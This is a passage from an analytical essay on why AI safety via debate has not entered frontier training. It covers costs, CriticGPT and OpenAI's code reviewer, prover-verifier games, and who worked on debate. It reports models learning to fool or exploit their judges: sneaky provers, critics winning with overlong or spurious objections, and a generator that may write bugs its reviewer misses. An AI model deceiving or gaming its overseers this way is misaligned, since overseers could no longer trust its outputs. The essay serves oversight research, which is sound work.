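| Updating the weights | 4 million | $0.36 | $1.44 |

The total is about $2.60 per step, which they put at around $2.50, or $250 for a 100-step run. Testing four versions with three runs each would cost $3,000. They warn that a larger or newer model could easily cost ten times as much. The token counts appear to leave out the judge.

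Under the same assumptions, training a proposer with no opponent would cost about 60 cents a step, so these debates cost roughly four times as much. The ratio is this high partly because the replies could be as long as the original solution, and it would probably be lower for long tasks. At the same prices, writing a million-token solution and learning from it would cost about $0.66. A critic that read the whole solution, wrote a short objection and learned from it would add about $0.48, or around 70%.

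DeepMind's method has a different overhead. With two questions and groups of eight, RLAIF would train the proposer on 16 solutions. If debate training used one question for each role, the model would write nine solutions and 16 critiques, but only eight of the solutions would train the proposer. Debate training's lower learning rate also adds steps. Kenton and colleagues describe progress as a percentage of each run, so the difference in total compute is unclear.

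### Whether the software explains the absence

These obstacles probably delayed debate. Kenton and colleagues report that it complicates the code and makes reinforcement learning harder. Before 2025, a team would have had to build much of the software itself, and *SPIRAL* describes earlier researchers avoiding the difficulty by using simpler games, smaller networks or stored data. This explanation has weakened since then, because several groups have published working systems, some with public code.

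Frontier developers have also trained opposing models themselves. Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in 2023, though in debates without replies, which are much easier to organise. DeepMind has now trained both sides of a debate with a Gemini-class model. OpenAI trained its automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the attacker and the models defending against it earned opposing rewards. An attack has a clearer outcome than an argument, but in both cases the training system has to handle two learners with conflicting rewards.

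Moonshot has gone further in a cooperative setting. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) describes how the company trained Kimi K2.5 to create and direct up to 100 sub-agents. Of the industrial systems the survey covers, Kimi is the only one whose developer has publicly disclosed training the coordinating model with reinforcement learning. OpenAI's Codex also runs several agents in parallel, but that alone does not show that OpenAI trained it this way.

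The same caution applies to claims that debate would not fit developers' internal systems. It is an inference that the software behind Claude, GPT or Gemini shares the documented limits of the open frameworks. It is also an inference that software able to run GPT-Red or DeepMind's experiment could add debate to the training of a released model. Production training mixes many kinds of task, and each might need its own role averages, length limits and checks on whether the critic is winning fairly. No developer has published an estimate of how much work this would take.

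Engineering difficulty also matters less when a method offers a large benefit. Moonshot built a new training method to coordinate its agents, and OpenAI built a self-play system to find attacks that human testers missed. DeepMind's debate run improved peak accuracy by about two points on problems where RLVR did even better. That gives a product team much less reason to add a second learner.

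## Critic models, the part of debate that reached production

A critic model can help a person judge an answer without a debate. It points out flaws, which the person can read before grading the answer or relying on it, and developers don't have to train a second model to argue back. OpenAI tested this idea on summaries in 2022 and later developed it into a code reviewer, which by late 2025 checked every proposed change to the company's own software.

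### Critiques of summaries

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries by imitating human-written critiques. Each summary covered one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. The same model learned to write the summaries and to criticise them, so the critic should have known whatever the writer knew.

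People then looked for flaws in summaries, either unaided or with up to eight of the model's critiques. With the critiques, they found about 50% more flaws, many of them minor. To check whether people were just accepting the model's suggestions, the researchers included summaries that contractors had written to mislead, usually with one hidden flaw each. People found the hidden flaw 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The contractors judged about the same share of people's criticisms valid in both cases (71% and 73%).

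Saunders and colleagues also tested a rough version of what they called "2-step debate", in which an answer counts as good only if the critic cannot find a convincing objection to it. The critic wrote several critiques of each summary in a pair, one honest and one misleading, and a model trained on human ratings of critiques picked the most helpful critique of each. The summary whose best critique scored lower won. Accuracy rose as the critic generated more critiques, but it levelled off below that of a simpler model that predicted whether a person would find a flaw in the summary. They concluded that a naive 2-step debate would probably do worse on this task than ordinary human feedback.

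Part of the trouble may have been that the judge rated how valid and helpful a critique was, but not how serious the flaw was. In one published sample, the top-scoring critique was that "principals" should be "principles", which is correct but has little to do with whether the summary is misleading. The summaries were also easy enough for people to assess that debate had little to add. Saunders and colleagues also thought debate could be harder to get working than showing critiques to a person, because debate needs a reliable judge of critiques, whereas a person can read several and ignore the bad ones. This is a specific technical reason, from researchers at a frontier developer, for building the critic first. They describe an alternative called recursive reward modelling, in which critics help people grade answers and developers train models on the improved grades. Further critics can then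 critique the first ones.

### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*. They used RLHF to train CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family, which reviewed code that ChatGPT had written.

Most of its training data began with a contractor inserting a subtle bug into a piece of ChatGPT's code and explaining it in writing, as if they had caught it in a review. In one example, a function should create several separate lists, but the altered version creates several references to the same list, so a change to one changes them all. The researchers asked contractors to check that an existing critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts, and updated that critic twice during the project, which kept the bugs difficult.

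The contractor, who already knew what was wrong with the altered code, then ranked several critiques of it. These rankings served as the human preferences for RLHF. Critics trained only on unaltered code, where raters didn't know of a bug in advance, performed much worse, probably because raters disagreed more often about which critique was better.

Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones more than 80% of the time on code with inserted bugs, and 63% of the time on code with ChatGPT's own bugs that an earlier reviewer had caught. The human critics were experienced contractors who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each task, though they sometimes didn't know a particular software library.

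OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the announcement of CriticGPT, reports that people with CriticGPT's help "outperform those without help 60% of the time". This is how often a second contractor preferred the assisted person's critique, so 50% would mean the help made no difference. It does not mean that reviewers were right 60% of the time or caught 60% more bugs. CriticGPT working alone beat unassisted people slightly more often than the human-machine teams did (62.8% against 60.4%), but the teams invented fewer bugs than CriticGPT alone.

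CriticGPT still often invented bugs, less than ChatGPT did but much more than people did. Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones, because a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real one. The researchers added a search procedure that generated 28 candidate critiques and could favor longer or shorter ones. This let them choose a balance between missed bugs and false alarms, but they did not know which balance would produce the best training data.

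### Better critiques and better verdicts

A critique helps RLHF only if it improves the grade a person gives, and the evidence that critiques do this is mixed. McAleese and colleagues ran the critic on ChatGPT training data that a first rater had called flawless, most of it unrelated to code. When the critic reported a problem, a person who read its critique lowered the rating substantially 24% of the time. In a separate check without critiques, second raters gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The comparison favors the critic, because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem, but it suggests that the critic found real errors in data OpenAI was using.

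The team got a less encouraging result when it measured the accuracy of verdicts directly. Contractors saw two solutions to a difficult programming problem, one that passed its tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to say which was which without running any code. An early version of the critic did not help them significantly. The researchers suspected this was because they had sampled ChatGPT many times to get a correct solution to each problem, but gave the critic much less computing power to examine it. Later experiments with stronger models, discussed above, found that critiques helped some model judges on programming tasks, so the 2024 critic may have been too weak.

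McAleese and colleagues also did not test whether training on grades made with a critic's help would produce a better model. They considered this the ideal experiment but too expensive, and assumed that catching more bugs would lead to better training. They acknowledged that a critic could introduce consistent errors into the grades, which a model could learn to exploit, and that a single critique might be much weaker than an interactive method such as debate.

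### What OpenAI has confirmed

In June 2024, OpenAI wrote that it was "beginning the work to integrate CriticGPT-like models into our RLHF labeling pipeline". There appears to be no later public confirmation that OpenAI completed the work or trained a released model on grades that people made with a critic's help. Human grades were still important in March 2026, when Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI described reward models trained on millions of human preference judgements. A critic could have helped people make some of those judgements without any mention in a system card.

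The one later remark about CriticGPT's usefulness is discouraging but inconclusive. In *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) wrote that earlier research such as CriticGPT had shaped their methods but "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice". Their paper is about tools for reviewing working software, where a critic must handle much longer and more complicated code than the short answers CriticGPT was given. A critic that fails at that could still help someone grade a ChatGPT reply.

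### A reviewer for working software

The public record is much clearer about the system that Trębacz and colleagues built. OpenAI trained a code reviewer as part of two coding models, gpt-5-codex and gpt-5.1-codex-max. It examines pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code. Earlier reviewers usually saw only the changed lines and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This one can search the whole repository and run code, so it can notice, for example, that a harmless-looking change breaks a function in another file. An ordinary GPT-5 model caught more critical issues and raised fewer false alarms when the team gave it this access. Training it specifically for code review improved it further.

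The team chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because developers stop using a tool that wastes their time. They wanted comments that maximise

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a correct comment saves a developer 60 minutes, checking any comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If the comment is 80% likely to be right, its expected value is 48 − 10 − 4, or 34 minutes saved. At 30%, it is 18 − 10 − 14, a loss of 6 minutes, so the reviewer should not make the comment. Even a correct comment can be worthless if it saves too little time, such as one about a typo in private notes.

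By late 2025 the reviewer checked every pull request inside OpenAI, and it handled more than 100,000 a day from outside users. Over 80% of developers' reactions to its comments were positive, and developers changed their code after about 53% of comments. These are OpenAI's own figures, and neither percentage measures accuracy. People who react to a comment may not be typical, and a developer may change a line to satisfy the reviewer without believing it was wrong. Developers can also reject correct comments. Trębacz (2025), in a talk also titled *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, described rejecting comments on her own code and finding, after an hour of investigation, that the reviewer had been right.

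The same underlying model writes and reviews the code, so it might learn to write bugs that it overlooks as a reviewer. Authors changed their code after 46% of the reviewer's comments on pull requests written entirely by OpenAI's Codex agent, compared with 53% for human-written ones. Trębacz and colleagues consider these rates similar enough to suggest that the reviewer still works on Codex's code. The reviewer may be slightly worse at judging that code, or people may care less about polishing code they did not write. In a separate test, the reviewer found a large share of known serious bugs while using far fewer tokens than the generator had. As the team reduced the reviewer's budget, its performance fell faster on Codex's code than on human code. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it could not reveal the kinds of bugs that both the reviewer and its human users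 miss.

### Checking output and supplying reward

The reviewer examines code after a model or a person has written it. When a developer fixes a bug the reviewer found, the software becomes safer, but the fix alone does not change the model that wrote the bug. Training the reviewer also changes the weights it shares with the generator, but this differs from rewarding the generator for code that passes review.

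OpenAI uses automated checks as rewards when it trains models to write code, and Trębacz and colleagues explain why these should differ from the reviewer that users see. Many false alarms are acceptable in a training check if it catches more mistakes, and the check can use task information that a reviewer would have to guess. They warn that if one system did both jobs, the generator might learn to pass its checks by writing overcautious or oddly styled code, which would be harder to review. They don't describe the training checks in enough detail to show whether any of them write critiques, and nothing in their account suggests that a critic is rewarded for defeating the generator.

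Trębacz thought that developers' reactions, and the bugs that reviews fail to prevent, could provide training signals for recursive reward modelling. The developer would then be somewhat like a judge whose verdicts train the critic. This would be a debate only if the generator also gained reward when the critic lost.

*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows another way to use critiques in training. A strong model answers a question, a weaker model comments, and the strong model revises its answer. On 60 competition mathematics problems, critiques from a small Qwen model raised a larger Qwen model's accuracy from 71.7% to 75%, or two more problems. The researchers then train the strong model to behave without the critique as it does with one. They keep only critiques that lead to a correct revised answer, so although the method has no opponent and no judge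 choosing a winner, someone must still be able to recognise a correct answer.

### A sneaky opponent

OpenAI also tested a training game closer to debate, which was meant to make models write solutions that people could easily check (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). When the researchers trained a model on grade-school mathematics and rewarded only correct answers, it became accurate but its solutions became hard to follow. People with 45 seconds to check each solution made more mistakes than they had with the model's solutions from before the training.

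The researchers then had a single model play two roles. As the "helpful prover", it tried to write correct solutions that would convince a much smaller model, the verifier. As the "sneaky prover", it tried to convince the verifier of wrong ones. Between rounds, they trained a new verifier on solutions that included the provers' latest, using known answers to label each as right or wrong.

The reward that worked best depended first on how convincing a solution was, and only then on whether it was correct. Suppose the verifier gives four of the helpful prover's solutions scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1, which average 0.5. The two below average each receive a reward of −1, whether they are correct or wrong. The two above average receive their distance from it, positive if correct and negative if wrong, so a correct first solution receives +1.5 and a wrong second solution receives −0.5. In the sneaky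 role, the signs for these two are reversed, so the wrong one receives +0.5.

Over several rounds, the sneaky prover needed more training to fool the verifier. The helpful prover became more accurate, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. Its final solutions were about as easy to check as the original model's and more often correct, but less often correct than those of the model trained on answers alone. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss of accuracy a "legibility tax". They suggest that a developer might avoid much of it by letting one model reason freely and training another to rewrite the result for readers.

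The two provers have conflicting goals, but they never answer each other. The verifier reads one solution at a time, so the helpful prover cannot point out the sneaky prover's error. Kirchner and colleagues compare their set-up to a single-turn debate in some respects and to consultancy in others. The game also depends on known answers, both to train the verifier and to decide which prover has done its job. The researchers suggest, but did not test, two possibilities for tasks without known answers. The habit of writing clearly might carry over, or the verifier could rely on other signals, such as whether separate solutions agree.

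### A fragment of debate or a different method

The table compares these systems with the main version of debate in the 2026 DeepMind run.

| | CriticGPT | OpenAI's code reviewer | Prover-verifier game | DeepMind's debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | None | None | Sneaky prover | Critic |
| Opposed rewards | No | None described | Yes, between roles and with the verifier | Yes, the two rewards add up to 1 |
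| Rebuttal | No | Not in the training described | No | Only in some runs |
| Judge | Contractors, then a reward model | Developers, once deployed | Small model, retrained each round | Weaker model, never retrained |
| Joint training | Critic only | Two tasks in one model | Two provers in one model | Proposer and critic in one model |
| Needs known bugs or answers | Mostly inserted bugs | Not specified | Yes | No, except to measure accuracy |

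The critic can reasonably be called a fragment of debate. Saunders and colleagues place two-step debate and one round of critic-assisted grading at the same level in complexity theory. Both are meant to settle whether there is an answer to which nobody can find a valid objection. In the experiments with model judges described earlier, a single critique also accounted for most of the benefit, so leaving out rebuttals may lose little. In principle, CriticGPT could be turned into a simple debate by adding one rule, that the critic gains and the code's author loses when a judge upholds an objection.

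However, that rule would change what the critic learns. CriticGPT's raters marked it down for nitpicks and invented bugs. OpenAI's reviewer can leave no comment, and it commented on only 36% of the pull requests that Codex had written by itself. But the critic in DeepMind's debate can also earn reward by attacking correct solutions. Developers would have good reason to avoid that incentive if they wanted an honest reviewer, though they might accept it if their aim was to stop a proposer from fooling its judge.

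CriticGPT and a critic in a debate also learn from different mistakes. CriticGPT was trained on bugs that people had thought to insert, and its developers had to keep asking for harder ones. In a debate, the proposer produces new mistakes as it improves, and nobody has to know in advance where they are. This difference matters most when people can no longer find the errors themselves, which is the problem debate is meant to solve. In this respect, CriticGPT looks more like a different method that shares a component with debate. Its success shows that models can write useful objections, which debate requires, but not that training two models against each other would make either more reliable.

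A company can also justify a code reviewer much more easily than debate. OpenAI can count how many comments lead to a fix, and a single serious bug caught before release might pay for many reviews. Debate's benefit would have to appear in the trained model, and measuring it would require comparing models trained with and without an opponent. McAleese and colleagues had found even the equivalent experiment for CriticGPT too expensive.

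## Where debate research was done, and by whom

Debate has no obvious commercial payoff, so it depends heavily on the people who believe in it. Few researchers have worked on it, and many of them have changed employers since 2018. If they mostly worked far from the teams that train released models, that alone might explain why debate never reached production. Their careers offer a way to test this, although the public record is much clearer about where people worked than about why a company chose one method over another.

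### OpenAI, 2018 to 2024

OpenAI already knew how to train agents against each other when it announced debate in 2018. It compared the training to the self-play used for the Go program AlphaGo Zero and for OpenAI's own system for the video game Dota 2.

Irving led OpenAI's Reflection team, according to LawZero's short biography, *Geoffrey Irving*. Irving's 2019 slides, *Safety at OpenAI*, show the team in the Safety division, and work on reinforcement learning and natural language in a separate Capability division. The debate researchers were therefore separate from the people building language models, at least on paper. But Irving and Christiano also worked on RLHF, which OpenAI later used to train its products. Resolution credits Irving with an important early role in establishing RLHF at both OpenAI and DeepMind, and Christiano counts making RLHF practical at OpenAI among his main contributions.

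No models could debate yet, so the team used human debaters and judges. This work ended in 2020 with the discovery of the obfuscated arguments problem, which Barnes and Christiano published in December. Irving had moved to DeepMind by then. Amodei's departure became public the same month, and Christiano left in January 2021, so OpenAI had lost all three researchers who had proposed debate in under three years.

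Christiano has said he left OpenAI to do more conceptual and theoretical research, and that he would probably have left sooner if he had not had to manage the alignment team after Irving's departure. OpenAI said that Amodei and the colleagues who left with him would probably focus less on product development and more on research. Neither Christiano nor OpenAI mentioned debate in these explanations, and it would be conjecture to say that anyone left because the experiments had stalled.

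Jan Leike then took over OpenAI's alignment team. He had proposed recursive reward modelling in 2018, while at DeepMind, and OpenAI's later work on critiques followed that approach. Debate's advocates had left, and the change of leadership may well have contributed to the move away from debate, but there were also technical concerns. Barnes and Christiano had found a serious flaw in debate before Leike arrived. Saunders and colleagues, who included Leike, said they started with critiques because debate needs a reliable judge of critiques.

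In July 2023, OpenAI created the Superalignment team under Leike and its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that safety had come second to products and that the team had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. His account does not explain the turn away from debate, which had happened at least two years earlier. Work on critics continued after the team was disbanded.

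### Anthropic and New York University

Amodei, one of debate's three inventors, has been chief executive of Anthropic, a frontier developer, since 2021. By 2023 the company had researchers working on debate with a group at New York University (NYU). Bowman, who worked with both, described the collaboration in a talk, *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*. Michael, Mahdi and Rein ran the experiments with human debaters at NYU, while Radhakrishnan led the work with language models at Anthropic.

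The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* describes several differences between their version of debate and the 2018 proposal. The judge reads the whole argument instead of following one disputed point down to a simple fact. Experimenters train the judge extensively on questions with known answers. A debate can also end undecided if neither side makes a complete case, so a debater cannot win with an argument just because nobody can find its flaw. As a result, some questions take enormous resources to settle, or cannot be settled at all. Bowman accepted this because he cared more about being able to trust the system's answers than about answering every question.

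Radhakrishnan's training run aimed only to find out whether models at the level of Claude 2 were good enough for debate research. He concluded that they probably were, and proposed a more demanding test. Researchers would train a judge on several kinds of task with known answers, then freeze it and train the debaters on a new kind of task. If the judge became reliable on the new task too, debate would have worked there without known answers. Bowman also called this kind of transfer a big open question.

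The partners also lacked suitable tasks. In a long enough debate about a story, the debaters eventually quote the entire story, so the judge can read it and ignore their arguments. Rein therefore led the creation of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions that experts in other fields usually get wrong even with a search engine. GPT-4 with search answered only 39% of them correctly, and Bowman thought models were not yet good enough to debate them. GPQA later became a standard test of what models know, a much more prominent use than Bowman had planned.

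Some of this work continued in 2024. Radhakrishnan and Bowman worked with Khan and colleagues on the study of persuasive debaters, and Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters at NYU using an open model. The two accounts of Anthropic's plans date from 2023, so they don't show whether the company later carried out those plans, dropped them or continued in private. They show that Anthropic had senior support, interested researchers and the ability to run reinforcement learning on its own model. Its researchers named weak models and too few tasks as the obstacles at the time, not a shortage of people or access.

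### Google DeepMind

In a hiring post from around 2022, DeepMind said that Irving's next team there, Scalable Alignment, had a few focused projects to apply the most promising methods to the strongest models available, and that it worked closely with the group that did large-scale pretraining. DeepMind gave debate as an example of how to help people supervise capable systems and said the team was continuing "to build out towards debate and generalizations".

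The post also described debate loosely, as the idea that "agents should critique themselves", and predicted that the final method would differ from the 2018 game in many ways. In its early projects, the team worked on components that a debate might need. *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (Filan, 2022), an interview, covers three of these projects. In one, language models searched for inputs that made other models misbehave. In another, a system called GopherCite supported its claims with quotations that a reader could check. The third was about how uncertain a reward model should be about its own scores.

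Some of these components reached production at OpenAI, where people with a background in this research helped build them. McAleese and Trębacz, who had worked on GopherCite with Irving, moved there and helped build CriticGPT, and Trębacz later worked on the code reviewer. In both systems, the critic has no opponent.

Irving left DeepMind in December 2023, but its debate research continued. The large study of inference-time debate followed in 2024, and in 2026 the Amplified Oversight team trained both sides of a debate. The team's two lead authors, Kenton and Brown-Cohen, were already working on debate, and *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists both among DeepMind's safety researchers. Brown-Cohen had also written the doubly-efficient and prover-estimator papers with Irving, so the same person worked on both the theory and the training run at DeepMind. Kenton and colleagues plan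 to continue the work, partly to make it harder for the critic to fool the judge.

About four years passed between the hiring post and the published training run, partly because the team chose to study untrained debaters first. The models may also have been too weak until recently, or other safety work may have seemed more urgent. DeepMind has not published an explanation for the delay.

### The UK institute and the groups around it

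Irving joined UK AISI expecting to give up technical safety research to advise on policy. He believed that most of the research he cared about belonged inside AI companies, which had better access to large models. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), he calls this view "a bad take" and argues that independent researchers can do far more than he had assumed.

By May 2025, UK AISI had an alignment team whose first project was debate. Its research agenda proposes writing a safety case for a method, finding the gaps in it, and paying outside specialists to work on them. This approach produced the debate safety case sketch by Buhl and colleagues. The agenda calls first for a theoretical argument that the method is safe, and also for experiments to check the theory and engineering to make the method efficient. Seven years after debate was proposed, the agenda's list of open problems included running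 debates with people or current models to verify "that the debate game actually works".

The institute funded outside work mainly through the Alignment Project, which it launched in July 2025. The project received more than 800 applications from 42 countries and announced its first 60 grants in February 2026, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The funding totalled £27 million, or about £450,000 per project, and the backers included Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

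Debate was a small part of what this money supported. The announcement describes three projects in detail, on the economics of incentives, more predictable training algorithms, and an AI system that LawZero is designing to be safe. LawZero's system comes closest to debate, because one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The institute promised another round for the summer, but UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* now describes a similar programme in 2026 as unlikely, without giving a reason. Several of the institute's alignment researchers left around that time, but any link between their departure and the decision is conjecture.

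Irving, debate's best-known advocate, announced his own departure in May 2026. He gave family reasons for moving back to the San Francisco Bay Area, and he remains an adviser to the institute. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time there on safety cases and 20% on broader questions. By the end, he spent only about 20% on alignment and the rest on other kinds of AI risk.

In June he and two colleagues from the institute, Alex Holness-Tofts and Jacob Pfau, founded Resolution, first called Sequent, with researchers from Timaeus, a nonprofit that studies how neural networks learn. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, which would make it very large for a group focused on alignment theory. It has since announced a $160 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. Debate is part of one of its five research areas, and its founders do not think any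 single approach is likely to succeed by itself.

The founders considered joining an AI company instead, which would have given them access to models, better security and a view of how training was going. They decided against it partly because they may need to warn loudly about problems they find, which is easier from outside. They also think safety research at the companies has narrowed to too few approaches, and that even researchers hired to try something different get drawn into more urgent work.

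Arcadia Alignment does more of the day-to-day testing of debate. It is an eight-person team in London within the charity Arcadia Impact, and it works closely with the institute's alignment researchers. A grant from the Alignment Project funds the research for a year. Arcadia Impact describes three projects. One is to check that debate protocols work in practice and then apply them to alignment tasks that are harder to grade. The other two concern models' motivations and automated alignment research.

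Arcadia Alignment hopes to build "an open, empirical science of debate training". It plans to compare its best-of-N results with full training runs. If the best-of-N tests, which need less compute, predict the results of training, other groups will be able to reject bad protocols without access to a developer's systems.

### Whether staffing explains the absence

Working outside the companies has limited what independent researchers can test. Arcadia's team could sample answers from Claude but could not retrain it, and the team turned off the debaters' private reasoning to save money. Arnesen, Wells, and Guan and Hou all did their debate training on open models with at most about 30 billion parameters. Irving still thinks research that requires full-scale reinforcement learning goes most smoothly inside a company. When OpenAI announced its $7.5 million contribution to the Alignment Project,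 it said frontier developers were uniquely placed to do research that needs their models and computing power. Resolution's founders say no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet changed how developers train frontier models.

Small training runs are affordable, however. Wells and a fellow participant in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety researchers, trained debaters and estimated the cost at $250 a run. Even at ten times that cost, about $120,000, or a fifth of an average Alignment Project grant, would pay for nearly 50 runs. Such runs can settle many questions about rewards and rules, but not whether debate improves a frontier model that is learning thousands of other tasks at the same time.

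This explanation fits the companies themselves much less well. Anthropic trained Claude 2 to debate in 2023 under a chief executive who had helped invent the method. DeepMind had a team that included debate in its plans, worked with the builders of the company's largest models, and eventually trained a Gemini-class model. OpenAI had all three original authors. All three companies had researchers who understood debate and the means to try it, though any of them may have assigned too few people to the work.

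Many of the people who worked on debate also developed RLHF, including Christiano, Irving and Amodei at OpenAI. They were separate from the Capability division, but RLHF still reached products. It worked with the language models of the time, while debate needed models that could follow an argument and answer it. Anthropic's 2023 debates still left out replies for this reason.

Companies also adopt training methods developed elsewhere. Researchers at Stanford University introduced DPO in 2023, and Meta used it the following year to train Llama 3. DPO was simple to add to an existing system, and developers could see a benefit quickly. If debate had been as simple to add and had shown a benefit as quickly, its supporters' distance from production would probably have mattered less.

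Staffing better explains why the evidence arrived so late. So few people worked on debate that a single change of job or priorities could delay the next experiment by years. Different groups also often did the human studies, theory and training, so when one group found a problem, it could take a long time for another to test a solution. For example, Barnes and Christiano reported the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020. Brown-Cohen and Irving published a protocol meant to deal with it in 2025, but the DeepMind training run a year later used simpler rules.

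Irving also suggests a cause inside the companies. He thinks their safety teams favor a narrow range of methods, partly because they concentrate on work that only they can do and partly because of culture and "a dose of groupthink". His view deserves some weight because he has worked at two of these companies. However, he now runs an organisation founded on the belief that the companies are neglecting good ideas. His account could explain why DeepMind took so long to train debaters. It fits less well with OpenAI, where researchers tried debate with people, found a specific problem, and moved on to a simpler method that their colleagues could use.

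## Too early or a failure: the arguments and what would tell them apart

The evidence so far supports three explanations for debate's absence from frontier model training. Debate may have barely had a fair test, it may have been tested enough and failed, or ordinary critic models may have taken over the part of it that worked. Researchers could now run experiments for which these explanations predict different results.

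### The case that debate is early

Debate is meant for work that a judge cannot check, but much recent progress has come from training on tasks that a program can check. Li and colleagues describe such tasks as a core driver of what models can now do. On these tasks, a debate could at best reach the verdict that the automatic check already gives. Developers therefore had little use for debate while reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) was becoming routine, and its absence from training in that period is weak evidence of how well it would work on tasks without automatic checks.

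Li and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs a social science study. It might calculate hundreds of statistics for different groups and then build its paper around the most surprising one, because nobody told it not to. Every number in the paper could be correct, so an automatic check would find nothing wrong. A critic that could see the agent's work might point out the hundreds of results it left out.

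Debate was proposed in 2018, but the serious tests came years later. In 2023, Anthropic's debaters could not engage with each other's arguments, and DeepMind published its training run only in August 2026. Kenton and colleagues conclude from that run that debate helps mainly during training, by keeping the judge from gradually being fooled. If they are right, the many experiments with untrained debaters could not have shown this benefit.

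### The case that it has failed

A sceptic could reply that researchers have blamed weak models for years. Irving and colleagues thought the language models of 2018 could not debate well enough, Radhakrishnan suspected the same of Claude 2, and Khan and colleagues hoped the next generation of models would judge better. Models have improved greatly since then, but no published experiment shows trained debaters clearly beating the best simpler method on the same task. Judges did better by reading a story than by hearing a debate about it. On code and puzzles, a single critique helped about as much as a full debate. In mathematics, debate beat plain RLAIF, but the DeepMind team did not compare it with a judge that solves each problem before grading, so which of those works better is still unknown.

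The sceptic's best evidence comes from the DeepMind run. When the team set no word limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate, because the judge favoured long answers. Limits of up to 150 words solved this, but they stop a critic from fully explaining a subtle error. Kenton and colleagues think debate training will probably teach models to exploit the judge unless researchers restrict the players. They describe a similar problem in the work of Wells and colleagues, in which the proposer became more accurate while the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

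In another experiment, the DeepMind team used correct answers to train the critic. The critic learned to classify solutions as right or wrong accurately when that was its only task. When its reward depended on convincing the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly, perhaps because the judge was hard to persuade or its votes were noisy. A critic that can tell whether a solution is right can therefore still struggle to convince the judge.

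The 2018 proposal depends on lies being harder to tell than to refute. *The limits of AI safety via debate*, a forum post, began with six objections, and its writer withdrew most of them after a discussion with Rohin Shah, who later co-wrote the DeepMind paper. In one example, accepted physics is badly wrong and both debaters know it. The dishonest debater argues from the accepted theory, and a judge who stops early finds this more plausible. The discussion persuaded the writer that the honest debater can start by pointing out inconsistencies in the accepted theory, without first explaining a whole new one. Both agreed that the remaining question was whether lying is harder than refuting a lie. The answer probably varies with the judge, since pointing out an inconsistency only helps if the judge recognises it.

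### The case that critics are enough

Debate may also have partly succeeded. On this view, its useful component is a second model that looks for flaws, and OpenAI already uses one to review code. Arcadia Alignment found that adding a prompted critic improved accuracy, but selecting its most damaging critiques made no measurable difference overall.

Li and colleagues also cite, as "debate-like", large-scale training for mathematical reasoning by Shao and colleagues (2025), in which one model criticises a proof and another criticises the criticism. Supporters of debate could count this as an early success. But Li and colleagues do not mention opposing rewards, so it could equally be an example of developers using critics without making them compete.

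This view fits what developers have released better than the other two do. It fits the DeepMind results less well, because preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than RLAIF.

### Why debate is hard to test

Researchers can test whether debate works only on questions whose answers they know, but a developer can train on those answers directly and doesn't need debate. The DeepMind run used mathematics because the answers are known, so it did not show whether debate helps on the tasks debate is meant for.

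Arcadia Alignment arg ​ues that if debate training cannot help on checkable tasks, it almost certainly won't help on fuzzy ones. This is persuasive about the risk of the judge being exploited, because a judge is probably easier to mislead when it has nothing to check, but less persuasive about how much debate could help. DeepMind's judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself, so it needed a critic's help less than a judge that could solve none.

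Good datasets are also scarce. The problems must be hard enough that the proposer makes mistakes and the judge misses some of them, but the answer key must be reliable. Elasky and colleagues abandoned four datasets, including ZebraLogic and HumanEval+, because their models already solved almost every problem, and three more, including APPS, because the answer keys were poor.

These two problems make each other worse. Suppose a model solves 95% of the problems in a dataset, and the answer key is wrong for 4% of them. Grading with this key will count about 8.8% of the model's solutions as errors: the 5% that are wrong and another 3.8% that are right. A critic that correctly approved the 3.8% would appear to have missed 43% of the errors.

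Researchers can make an easy dataset harder by limiting the models, but this makes the test less realistic. Kenton and colleagues think Wells and colleagues limited their debaters to 768 tokens of reasoning because the model had nearly mastered the problems. Arcadia instead chose questions that Claude Sonnet got right less than 60% of the time. It later saw similar overall trends on 30 questions picked at random from those the model sometimes got right. This makes it less likely that choosing hard questions caused the original result. DeepMind's problems left plenty of room for improvement, but the dataset is proprietary, so outsiders cannot repeat the experiment on it.

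UK AISI lists datasets and benchmarks for debate among the research problems it wants others to work on. One partial solution is to use a stronger model in place of the answer key, as Ye and Benton did for stories and research plans. Another is to plant known flaws, as OpenAI did when training CriticGPT. Researchers could then test whether a debate exposes a planted flaw in a research plan, even if nobody knows the best plan. But planted flaws may be easier to find than those a proposer has learned to hide.

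### What a developer would have to show before relying on debate

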